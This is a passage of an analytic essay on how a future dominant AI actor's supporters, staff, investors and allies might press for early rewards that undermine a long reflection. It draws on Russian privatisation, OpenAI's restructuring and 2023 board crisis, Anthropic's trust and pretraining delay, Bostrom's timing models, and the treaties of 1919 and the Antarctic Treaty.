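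A much smaller group of owners clearly did help Yeltsin. In late 1995, after the voucher programme had ended, the government borrowed from a few banks and gave them shares in some of the country's most valuable companies as security. If the government failed to repay in 1996, the banks could sell the shares, in practice to their own affiliates. The banks' owners could expect to keep these companies only if Yeltsin stayed in office, and they supported his campaign with money and television coverage. A dominant AI actor might offer its supporters a similar reward, whose value depends on the actor staying in power.

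Critics such as Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist in the late 1990s, argued that Russia had privatised before it had the courts and company law to control the new owners. Many managers stripped their firms of assets instead of investing in them. The critics also thought the reformers were wrong to assume that owners would then demand the rule of law, since people who were still taking assets had good reason to prefer weak courts. Defenders, including Andrei Shleifer, an economist who had advised the programme, replied that managers were already stealing from state firms and that the realistic alternative to fast privatisation was no privatisation at all.

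Both sides may be partly right. The speed probably made a return to state ownership less likely, but it also fixed who owned what before anyone had worked out a fair way to decide, and later governments found the result very difficult to correct. A long reflection faces the same danger. An actor that distributed star systems quickly to protect a good constitution might succeed and still leave its descendants with an arbitrary distribution.

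Large owners were also less secure than small ones. Under Vladimir Putin the state jailed Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, and in 2004 a state company acquired its most valuable part. In the early 1990s the government had let tenants take ownership of their flats almost for free, and it has never tried to take those back on any significant scale. A ruler can confront one billionaire much more easily than tens of millions of households. A promised programme that reaches the whole public may therefore be harder to reverse than a much larger fortune in the hands of one supporter.

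### Promises of AI wealth and medicine

Some promises about AI commit people to much more than others. Elon Musk has said that AI and robots will bring a "universal high income", but this is a forecast that obliges nobody to pay. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made a more definite commitment when it pledged to spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. If the foundation spends the money on research, it can stop when the money runs out and leave nobody worse off than before. But if it pays for treatment that patients need for the rest of their lives, the patients and their doctors will have a strong claim on whoever could continue it.

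Governments more often create institutions. The law that made the American tax cuts permanent in July 2025 also set up investment accounts for children, with a $1,000 deposit from the government for those born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts will continue after the deposits end. Parents of children born in 2029 will have a simple and probably popular demand for the same deposit, and the banks that manage the accounts may well support it.

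A single payment to every citizen would be the easiest of these promises for a dominant actor to keep without settling anything. A yearly dividend, like the one Alaska pays from its oil fund, would soon become part of what people expected to live on. Its effect on the long reflection would still depend on whether citizens had a claim to a fixed sum or to a share of resources. As with early payments to supporters, economic growth would make a fixed sum less important. A public wealth fund with a permanent right to a fraction of everything, including resources that nobody had reached yet, would settle a large question about distribution before anyone debated it.

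### People who can't wait

Some of the people demanding early programmes would have a strong moral case, even though these programmes could threaten deliberation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and that superintelligent AI might prevent most of these deaths. At today's rate, about 6 billion people would die during a century's delay. People who are old, ill or poor today would lose the most from waiting, and would see none of the benefits of a better-considered future.

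Bostrom is writing about when to launch superintelligence, and he deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest calculation assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would give them about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases their life expectancy as long as

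(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

That is a break-even point between launching now and never launching, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk if waiting would reduce it. In his next model, safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying. If an immediate launch carried a 20 percent risk and research halved that risk every year, existing people would live longest, on average, with a launch after about two and a half years. For most of the risks and rates of progress he considers, the best delay is under ten years. It is longer mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research reduces it fairly slowly.

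These figures don't carry over to the long reflection. In Bostrom's models, waiting makes AI safer, whereas the reflection is meant to find out what is worth doing with it. More importantly, a dominant actor that already had superintelligence could use it for medicine straight away. Ord would let this kind of progress continue, and it need not involve any decision about distant galaxies. The 170,000 daily deaths are a strong objection to withholding medicine during the reflection, but a rather weak one to withholding only irreversible steps.

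Bostrom's results suggest that early medical programmes would make longer waits easier to accept. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, even without full superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than a ten-year wait carries today. The same should hold for supporters. A seventy-year-old official who expects to die at eighty-five has little reason to agree to a fifty-year deliberation, but he might agree after treatment that let him live for centuries. The actor would still have to persuade him that it would keep its word.

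Medicine wouldn't remove every reason for haste. Bostrom finds that even if people stopped dying, those who cared more about the near future than the distant one would still want a much better life reasonably soon. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner, because poor and sick people have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later launch. Most of a dominant actor's supporters would be neither poor nor sick, but they might use poor and sick people's claims to justify programmes they wanted for other reasons.

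Other people have attacked the argument more fundamentally. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to build superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65, so he objects to rushing partly on behalf of the existing people Bostrom set out to help. In the online discussion of the paper, another critic objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what people care about, such as their children's future and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a whole, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

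It seems right to weigh the objection about children against the whole case for speed, because many old people would accept an earlier death to make their grandchildren safer. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, since the young also care about their parents. They cancel less neatly if future generations count too. In earlier work that gave weight to everyone who might ever live, he found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. How much an actor should hurry therefore depends heavily on how much future people matter, which is one of the questions the long reflection is supposed to answer.

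A dominant actor could also wait too long. Bostrom describes how a delay might continue for ever without anyone being irrational. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time a new group with the same reasons for waiting has replaced them. Normally a competitor would end the delay by going ahead, but a single dominant actor has no competitors. The guards and officials who enforced the delay would also come to depend on it for their jobs, and might defend it as stubbornly as the beneficiaries of any other programme.

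## Staff and investors in AI companies

Many staff and investors in today's AI companies hold shares that gain value as the company grows, so they have a reason to hurry, unlike guards whose jobs depend on a delay. None of these companies is a dominant actor, but OpenAI has already faced a small version of the problem. It originally reserved most of any enormous future profits for a nonprofit with a duty to all of humanity, but gave up that arrangement before making such profits.

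### The profit cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a company that could take investment and offer employees something like shares. OpenAI (2019) announced that returns to investors and employees would be capped, at 100 times the amount invested for the first investors, and that the nonprofit would own everything above the cap. The company expected to earn far more than it would owe investors and employees if it built AI that could do most human work.

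This was somewhat like the reserve that a long reflection would need. OpenAI could reward its early supporters generously and still leave the largest sums to a body that had not yet said how it would spend them. (The Windfall Clause, a later proposal, would have AI companies promise part of any extreme profits to the public.) Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter came before some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold such stakes, and those directors could not vote on payouts.

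OpenAI said it expected to set limits below 100 times for later investors, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, explains that the company negotiated a limit with each of them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the limit was by then in single digits. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would pass 600 after ten years and 3,800 after twenty. The cap would therefore have done little to limit patient investors' returns unless the company grew even faster.

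### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On paper the board resembled Myerson's strong court, because it could remove the leader at any moment. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. On 20 November it announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer,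 Kevin Scott, then said publicly that the company would match their pay. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter.

Selectorate theory helps explain why the board lost so quickly. Unlike the challenger in that model, Microsoft could promise every employee a lasting place, so nobody who left needed to fear exclusion. The directors had nothing to offer the staff, because the company they controlled would have been worth very little without them.

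The staff also had money at stake that week, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead a few months after he returned.

People who were there disagree about how much this mattered. Staff accused the directors of incompetence in their letter, and said the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said in a 2024 podcast interview that staff had heard the company would collapse unless Altman came back. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team or cared about the work. She also thought that many were afraid to oppose him. Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressured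 to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft.

The motives for the dismissal are also in dispute. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board, which reported in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused the dismissal, not concerns about safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in The Economist that year that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

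The number of signatures on the letter doesn't show how much the money mattered, because an employee who thought the board was wrecking a good cause would have signed, and so would one who mainly wanted to sell shares. The crisis also didn't test whether staff would accept a delay, since the board hadn't asked for one. It's better evidence about power, because the board's legal right to dismiss a leader gave it little control once the people who did the work could leave together and keep their pay. Staff might have less of that power once AI could replace them.

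### What the investors asked for

Investors pushed to change the profit cap itself when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), these investors could ask for their money back if the company had not changed to a for-profit structure within two years.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank then set a larger condition. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement to arrange up to $40 billion in two payments, the first of $10 billion. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, and only $10 billion if it didn't. OpenAI's waterfall, the order in which it pays out its profits, included the caps, so keeping them would have cost the company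 up to $20 billion.

These investors wanted a better claim on profits that might be decades away, rather than early cash. OpenAI was losing money and expected to keep losing it for years. The investors asked while the company still needed them, as the supporters of a rising dominant actor might.

It is harder to tell whether the investors forced the change. OpenAI's managers negotiated these terms and had their own reasons to want a simpler structure, and an investor's deadline could help them win approval from a reluctant regulator. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment did not really constrain fundraising. But OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

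Zingales's argument is strong for the first investors but weaker for later ones, who had lower caps on their returns. Suppose an investor bought in when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion, with returns capped at five times the investment. Ignoring dilution, that investor would have had little more to gain once OpenAI was worth about $785 billion. By May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

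In May 2025, Altman gave a different reason for removing the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate the development of AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. That forecast may be right, but a generous cap takes little from investors unless one company pulls far ahead, so removing it matters most in the case where he thought it made sense.

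### Who gained from the change

Besides removing the cap, OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, OpenAI proposed to keep the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

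OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

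The effect on the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The table assumes the old limits would have allowed investors and staff to receive a combined $1 trillion. That total is invented, because OpenAI never published the real one.

| Total profits paid out over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
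| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

On these numbers, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement if profits stay below about $1.35 trillion, and worse if they go above that. At $100 trillion, investors and staff would get 74 percent of profits under the new arrangement, compared with 1 percent under the old one. If the old limits added up to more, the break-even point would be higher but the pattern would be the same.

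The table leaves out the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the Foundation receives extra shares, and the higher the price, the more it receives. This gives back some of what it lost in the largest outcomes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its stake at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The table also leaves out dilution, which shrinks the 26 percent whenever OpenAI sells new shares and the Foundation doesn't buy any.

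There is a reasonable case for the exchange. Under the cap, the nonprofit could have waited decades for money that might never come. It began 2025 with about $14 million. Announcing the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025). Money spent on safety before AGI arrives may well do more good than a much larger sum spent afterwards, although the Foundation granted only about $41 million in 2025.

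Still, the nonprofit was the one party whose job was to hold distant profits for everyone, and it accepted a smaller share of them in exchange for wealth it could use sooner. Its old claim may also have been weaker than it looked, because a rising cap would have let investors keep more each year, and directors who could agree to that change could agree to others. An actor that wanted to keep most resources uncommitted would need a reserve that its own trustees couldn't trade away.

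### What the nonprofit kept

The OpenAI Foundation's control of the company no longer depends on how much of it the Foundation owns, because a special Class N share lets the Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still control the board. A court would need a similar separation between ownership and control to keep its members from emptying a reserve.

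The regulators added conditions that require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The conditions also let a Foundation safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker rights for the Class N share, but it leaves the Foundation's board free to give up that share altogether.

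The directors may also be reluctant to use these powers. All of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, initially sat on the company's board too, and OpenAI promised only one more Foundation-only director within a year. Weissman, a critic of the deal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The current directors also know that when the board dismissed a popular chief executive in November 2023, staff threatened to leave and he was reinstated. Perhaps they would have more success halting one dangerous model, since staff would have less reason to leave over a postponed release.

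Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court to undo its reorganisation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also wanted Altman and Brockman dismissed, and OpenAI and Microsoft ordered to give up as much as $180 billion. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026).

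California's attorney general might still act. The office confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it was investigating OpenAI, and the investigation was continuing in July 2026. But reversing the change would become harder with each new group of owners. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its share to about 13 percent, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Brockman testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI has also filed its first papers for a stock market listing, which could spread its shares among millions of savers. They would be harder to dispossess than a few rich founders, as Russia's governments found with flats and oil companies.

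### Anthropic's trust and its delay

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company tried to protect its mission through control of the board, and never capped its investors' profits. Under the design it published in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock and chooses a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees own no shares, so they don't gain if the company grows faster.

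A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case an untried design went wrong, which is sensible for an experiment. But it means the trust can resist shareholders only while they disagree. If nearly all of them made the same demand, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, they could legally change any rules that stood in their way.

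Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision.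 Roger Dearnaley, commenting there, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

A company that had just taken $81 billion from new shareholders could therefore still choose to wait a little. The direct cost to those shareholders was probably modest. If they discount the future at 10 percent a year, a six-week delay in all future profits makes the company worth about 1.1 percent less. On a value of $1.75 trillion, that is about $19 billion, less than a tenth of the gain on the first day of trading. This estimate leaves out the risk of falling behind, which might cost much more. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

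Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the offering, before Amodei's announcement, as Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). We can't tell from these prices whether investors liked the delay, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without it.

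The delay may also have achieved very little. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is much less than six weeks, presumably because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its rivals haven't stopped training. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because a six-week delay can erase a good part of one company's lead while barely slowing the field as a whole.

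A dominant actor would have no close rival, so its investors would lose less from each week of waiting, and a delay would actually hold back the technology. But Anthropic's decision concerned a six-week delay to a model it still planned to train, so it is weak evidence of whether shareholders would tolerate a wait with no fixed end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, separates the steps Anthropic took voluntarily from the laws Amodei proposes, which include a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. The distinction matters for a long wait because a company can abandon a voluntary delay whenever its owners lose patience.

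### Staff who ask for a slower pace

Not all staff at AI companies want to go faster. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many signatories presumably owned shares that a slower pace might make less valuable.

They asked governments to prepare for restraint that could cover every company, whereas OpenAI's staff had threatened their own board with resignations in a 2023 letter. A person can consistently want all companies to slow down while opposing a pause by their own employer alone. This is encouraging for a long reflection. If staff are in a hurry mainly because of competitors, some of their haste should disappear once an actor is dominant and has none.

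Employees who would support a long delay might no longer be at the company. In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 would support a long delay. If 800 of them leave, supporters of delay fall from 20 percent of the staff to about 5 percent, before the company hires any replacements. An internal vote or protest that might have succeeded would then have almost no chance.

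Leaving could still be the better choice. If the departing staff were hard to replace, losing them might slow the company more than their objections had, and they could speak freely about what they had seen. A credible threat to leave might work even better, since the company can respond before losing anyone, but staff can carry it out only once. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they created another company at the frontier. So departures may spread caution through the industry without slowing it.

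Paying staff in shares can also affect who leaves and what they say afterwards. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. His case shows that some supporters will give up a great deal for a principle. But he had left the company by then, and colleagues who cared more about their shares had a reason to stay.

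The change of structure may have had a similar effect. Axios reported in 2024 that OpenAI's move towards becoming a product-focused company had attracted investors but had probably contributed to an exodus of long-serving staff. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two leading researchers had announced their departures the week before. Axios did not say how many people left for this reason. If more cautious employees tend to leave first, the remaining staff could be less willing to wait for moral reflection as the company approaches the point where waiting matters.

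### How far ahead investors look

Economists have long argued about whether companies neglect the distant future. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 percent said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project to meet one, even at a small loss of value.

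The executives were answering hypothetical questions, and the sacrifices they considered were mostly small. Their answers still show pressure toward early rewards, because they would give up part of a larger future reward to avoid disappointing shareholders this quarter. Shareholders would be much more disappointed if a chief executive announced that most of the company's resources would go unused for fifty years.

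In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan defended investors against the complaint that they push companies to neglect long-term investments. He argued that critics had been saying this since about 1980, so the neglect should have led to low profits by then, but American corporate profits were close to record levels. Investors also put money into venture capital funds that may not repay them for ten years or more. If other investors were ignoring good long-term projects, these funds should have had little competition and earned unusually high returns, but on the whole they hadn't.

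Kaplan's argument doesn't rule out short-sighted managers in particular companies, since profits could have been even higher without them. But it fits AI investors well. They gave OpenAI tens of billions of dollars while it was losing money, which they wouldn't have done if they had held it to the executives' quarterly targets. Investors will evidently wait a long time if the reward is large enough.

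But ten or fifteen years, already a long wait for a venture fund, is very short for moral reflection. At an annual discount rate of 10 percent, delaying all of a company's profits by ten years removes 61 percent of their present value, and delaying them by a century removes more than 99.99 percent. The loss would be smaller if the untouched resources grew during the wait, and growth of 10 percent a year would eliminate it. Even then, investors would have to trust the actor to pay them a hundred years later, when it might no longer need them.

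People who own shares in an AI company can get their reward before it makes its largest profits by selling to someone who expects those profits, as OpenAI's staff were about to do in November 2023. A sixty-year-old engineer with shares doesn't have to live until the profits arrive to benefit from them, and the company pays out nothing when she sells.

Letting impatient staff sell their shares is an awkward solution for an actor that hopes to reflect first. A share is a claim on the company's profits for as long as the company exists, and the buyer pays full price for the distant profits too. If the company later decided to let humanity deliberate about how to use those profits, an engineer who had sold her shares would have no reason to object, but the pension fund that bought them would.

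## Allied states and promises made before victory

Allied governments could behave more like that pension fund than the engineer. A state doesn't grow old, so it may be willing to wait, but it can also hold on to a written promise for decades. The commitment problem gives an ally good reason to demand such a promise before it helps.

Woodrow Wilson went to the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 as the leader of the richest country in the world. He wanted to settle borders and colonies by principle, but his partners had promised some of the territory to one another before the war was won.

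### What the Allies had agreed in secret

Italy stayed neutral when war broke out in 1914, and both sides bid for its help. By March 1915 its foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, had a list of territorial demands. 1914-1918-online's *Italy and the Outbreak of the War* explains that he justified some by the Italians who lived there and others by what he called strategic security. Britain, France and Russia accepted most of the list in the secret *Treaty of London*, signed on 26 April 1915. Italy would use all its resources against their enemies, and in return it would get the Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste, Istria, Dalmatia and the Albanian port of Valona. Sonnino had not asked for Fiume (now Rijeka), an Adriatic port with a large Italian population, and the treaty left it to Croatia.

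Japan took its reward before its allies promised to support its claims. By November 1914 it had captured Germany's port and railway in the Chinese province of Shandong, as well as German islands in the Pacific. According to 1914-1918-online's *Japan's Entrance into the War in 1914*, these gains fulfilled Japan's war aim of expanding its empire before the war was five months old. In February 1917 Britain, France, Italy and Russia agreed to support Japan's claims to Shandong and the islands north of the equator, and Japan agreed to support Britain's claims to the islands south of it. China's government then made its own position worse by signing a separate secret deal with Japan near the end of the war, which Elleman describes in *24 September 1918—Sino-Japanese Shandong Agreement*.

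In July 1917 Wilson wrote to his adviser Edward House that Britain and France did not share America's ideas about the peace, but that America could force them to agree after the war because they would depend on its money. A dominant actor might reason the same way, tolerating its supporters' claims while it needs their help and planning to deal with those claims later. Wilson's Fourteen Points, published in January 1918, called for Italian borders that followed nationality and for an impartial settlement of colonial claims.

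### Fiume and Shandong

In Paris, Italy demanded Fiume as well as what the treaty had promised. This was probably a mistake, because Italy's strongest position was to ask only for what it had in writing. Minutes from 23 April 1919, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, show that the other leaders were more worried about what would happen if Italy gave up Fiume and insisted on its promised part of Dalmatia. Britain and France would then have to sign a peace with Austria that Wilson felt unable to sign. The demand for Fiume gave Britain and France a reason to hold back, since the same treaty left the port to Croatia.

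Wilson appealed to the public that day. According to the newspaper report *Adriatic Problem*, he argued that circumstances had changed completely since 1915. Austria-Hungary, which was supposed to lose territory under the bargain, had fallen apart, and many countries had since joined the war without knowing about the bargain. Orlando, the Italian prime minister, replied the next day in *Orlando's Statement* (1919), objecting that Wilson had published his views while the Italians were discussing a British compromise. The Italian delegation then left Paris for almost two weeks.

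*Treaty of London, 26 April 1915* recounts that Italy eventually received the Trentino, Trieste, South Tyrol and Istria, but not Fiume, most of Dalmatia or any colonies, and that nationalists complained the Allies had robbed Italy. In September 1919 the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio marched into Fiume with a small private army. Mussolini's government annexed the city in 1924.

Wilson's principle therefore prevailed in Fiume, where the treaty supported him, and mostly prevailed in Dalmatia, where the treaty was against him. But it was badly violated in South Tyrol, where more than 200,000 German speakers became subjects of Italy. A written promise evidently gave an ally a strong claim but no guarantee, and a partly broken promise left a grievance that others could exploit.

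Shandong was harder for Wilson, because Japanese troops were already there. An April 1919 newspaper report, *The Japanese Question*, says that neither Wilson nor the Chinese delegates knew about the 1917 agreements when the conference opened. China's chief delegate, Wellington Koo, argued that Japan had forced earlier agreements on his country. Wilson supported China, but the Italians had just walked out and he feared Japan would follow. On 30 April he accepted a settlement that gave Germany's rights in Shandong to Japan.

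Students in Beijing began what became the May Fourth movement a few days later, and China refused to sign the peace treaty. American diplomatic papers published by the Office of the Historian record strikes and a boycott of Japanese goods. *Wilson and Shandong* (Liao, 2022) describes how Japan agreed to return the province and its railway in 1922, around the time of the Washington Naval Conference. The bad settlement had lasted less than three years, whereas South Tyrol is still part of Italy. Japan had received a port, a railway and mining rights in a country that kept objecting, while Italy had received full sovereignty over territory from an empire that no longer existed.

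Wilson had less leverage than he had expected in 1917 because he needed his partners to join the League of Nations, which he thought might fail without Japan. A dominant actor could have the same difficulty if it wanted other countries to take part willingly in a long reflection. It might be able to disarm them, but it couldn't force them to deliberate honestly, so they could ask for concessions in return.

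### Mandates

The conference made the victors trustees, or *mandatories*, of Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces instead of formally giving them the territory. The trustees would govern on behalf of the League and report to it every year. Class A mandates, such as Iraq, were supposed to become independent fairly soon. Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies. In Class C, which included South West Africa and the Pacific islands, the trustee could apply its own laws as if the territory belonged to it.

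The choice of trustees was mostly a division of spoils. According to *The Japanese Question*, when the leaders discussed the Pacific, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, told them that arrangements for the islands had already been made. Japan got the northern islands, and Australia and New Zealand got most of the southern ones. A history quoted by Old Tokyo says Wilson didn't want to confront Japan over islands while he was disputing its claims in China, so he objected only to its control of Yap. AR Tour's *Paris Peace Conference, 1919* adds that he wanted no mandates for the United States, although House was closely involved in awarding them to others.

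Yet the mandates left the question of ownership open, which mattered later. Iraq became independent in 1932. South Africa tried to annex South West Africa after the Second World War, but the United Nations refused, and decades of legal argument over the old mandate helped to isolate South Africa. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990. If South Africa had annexed it in 1919, opponents would have had a much weaker case. But Namibians had to wait seventy years, and fight a war, for a decision that the mandate was supposed to keep open.

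Temporary trustees can also use up a territory's resources before anyone settles who will finally own it. Britain, Australia and New Zealand held the Pacific island of Nauru as a Class C mandate and mined its phosphate. By the time Nauru became independent in 1968, they had dug up about a third of the island and used up much of what made it valuable. If a dominant actor appointed allies as temporary trustees of other planets, it would have to limit what they could extract as well as what they could own.

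### How the Antarctic Treaty froze rival claims

Forty years after the Paris peace conference, twelve countries put off a territorial dispute over Antarctica without naming a winner or a trustee. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

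All twelve had worked in the region during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme of 1957–58, and they signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military activity and lets the parties inspect one another's stations. In the official text published by the United Nations, Article IV is carefully worded to avoid taking sides on the claims. A country that signs doesn't give up its claim or weaken its basis for one, and signing doesn't affect whether it recognises anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does there can support or undermine a claim.

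The rule about later actions probably made waiting acceptable. Without it, a country that let a rival build a station on its claimed land might appear to have consented. It would have to protest, build its own station and perhaps send troops. Under Article IV the rival's station has no legal effect, so a claimant does not weaken its claim by not responding. The United States and the Soviet Union also each gained some assurance that the other would not turn the continent into a military base.

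The freeze has lasted for more than sixty years. None of the seven has renounced its claim, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, and Russia and the United States still maintain a right to make one, but nobody has directly challenged the arrangement. Fifty-seven countries have joined, and 29 of them make the decisions by consensus.

The explanation is partly good drafting and partly that Antarctica is extremely expensive to exploit, so a country gives up little by waiting. The treaty's members came closest to permitting mining in 1988, when they negotiated a convention to regulate it. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. Countries still prepare for a time when their claims might matter. Argentina, for example, has kept families at one of its stations, where the first known birth on the continent took place in 1978.

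A similar rule might suit supporters who expect a share of space. They could register what they think the actor owes them, and the actor could agree that sending probes, building settlements or failing to press a claim would not strengthen or weaken anyone's case. But this would preserve existing claims while postponing them. If the Antarctic Treaty ended tomorrow, the same seven countries would still have their claims, and more than a hundred others would have none. The Antarctic agreement also depended on several countries being strong enough to cause problems for one another. A single dominant actor could break its own freeze without facing a comparable rival.

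### The common heritage on the seabed

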